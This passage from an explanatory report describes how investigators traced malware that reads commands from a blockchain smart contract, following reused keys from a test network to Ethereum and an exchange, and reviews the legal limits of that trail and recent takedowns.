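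Reading a blockchain normally leaves no trace of the victim, but the attackers' contract also adds an entry for each confirmed victim. Investigators could use these entries to estimate the number of victims and ask internet providers to warn them. The count would be rough, since several people can share an internet address and a home's internet address can change.

### Tracing a wallet to an exchange

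VMRay and Iknaio, an Austrian company that traces cryptocurrency, used the blockchain record in an investigation that began with a malware sample. Attackers had distributed the sample through a web address at a UK-based company. VMRay ran it in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing malware, and recorded which smart contract it read and how it requested the data.

The contract was on BNB Smart Chain's test network. The attackers had paid its fees with free coins, so there was no money to follow. Iknaio traced the contract to the wallet that had created it and the one that had funded its creation. It then found that the same cryptographic key had also been used on Ethereum's main network, where coins have real value.

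That step was possible because BNB Smart Chain and Ethereum use the same type of address, so a person who uses one key on both networks has the same address on each. The attackers could have avoided the connection by creating a new key for the test network, which is free, but people often reuse keys.

On Ethereum, the funding wallet had received money from another wallet that had transferred coins directly to and from a well-known cryptocurrency exchange. VMRay also reports signs that someone had bought BNB, the coin that pays for transactions on BNB Smart Chain's main network, and thinks it was probably for the malware operation. The contract on the test network didn't need real BNB, so the purchase may have paid for other contracts or been unrelated to the malware.

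The public trail stopped at the exchange. Regulated exchanges have to collect customers' identity documents, but investigators need a formal legal request to get them, which can take a long time if the exchange is in another country. The name on the account may also be false, because criminals can open accounts with stolen or forged documents. And a wallet that once sent money to an attacker doesn't necessarily belong to the attacker.

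VMRay and Iknaio shared the addresses with the authorities but did not name a suspect or the exchange. Their work produced a promising lead that only the police could pursue. Even correctly identifying a state-backed hacker might not lead to an arrest, because North Korea and Iran are unlikely to hand over people who work for them.

### Action since September 2026

No access provider, blockchain operator, police force or regulator seems to have announced action aimed specifically at blockchain dead drops between Chainalysis's report in September 2026 and early December. Private organisations led the GlassWorm operation, which took place four months before the report.

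The closest recent police operation targeted Sality, a botnet whose infected machines pass instructions to one another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes action in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, with help from CrowdStrike and Shadowserver. The operation showed that police and security companies can work together against a botnet that has no central server, but it didn't test whether they could get access providers to cooperate.

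Some providers may have acted without announcing it. The blockchain doesn't record a company's refusal to read a malicious contract, so outsiders would learn of it only if the company published the request or a researcher noticed that the lookup had stopped working.
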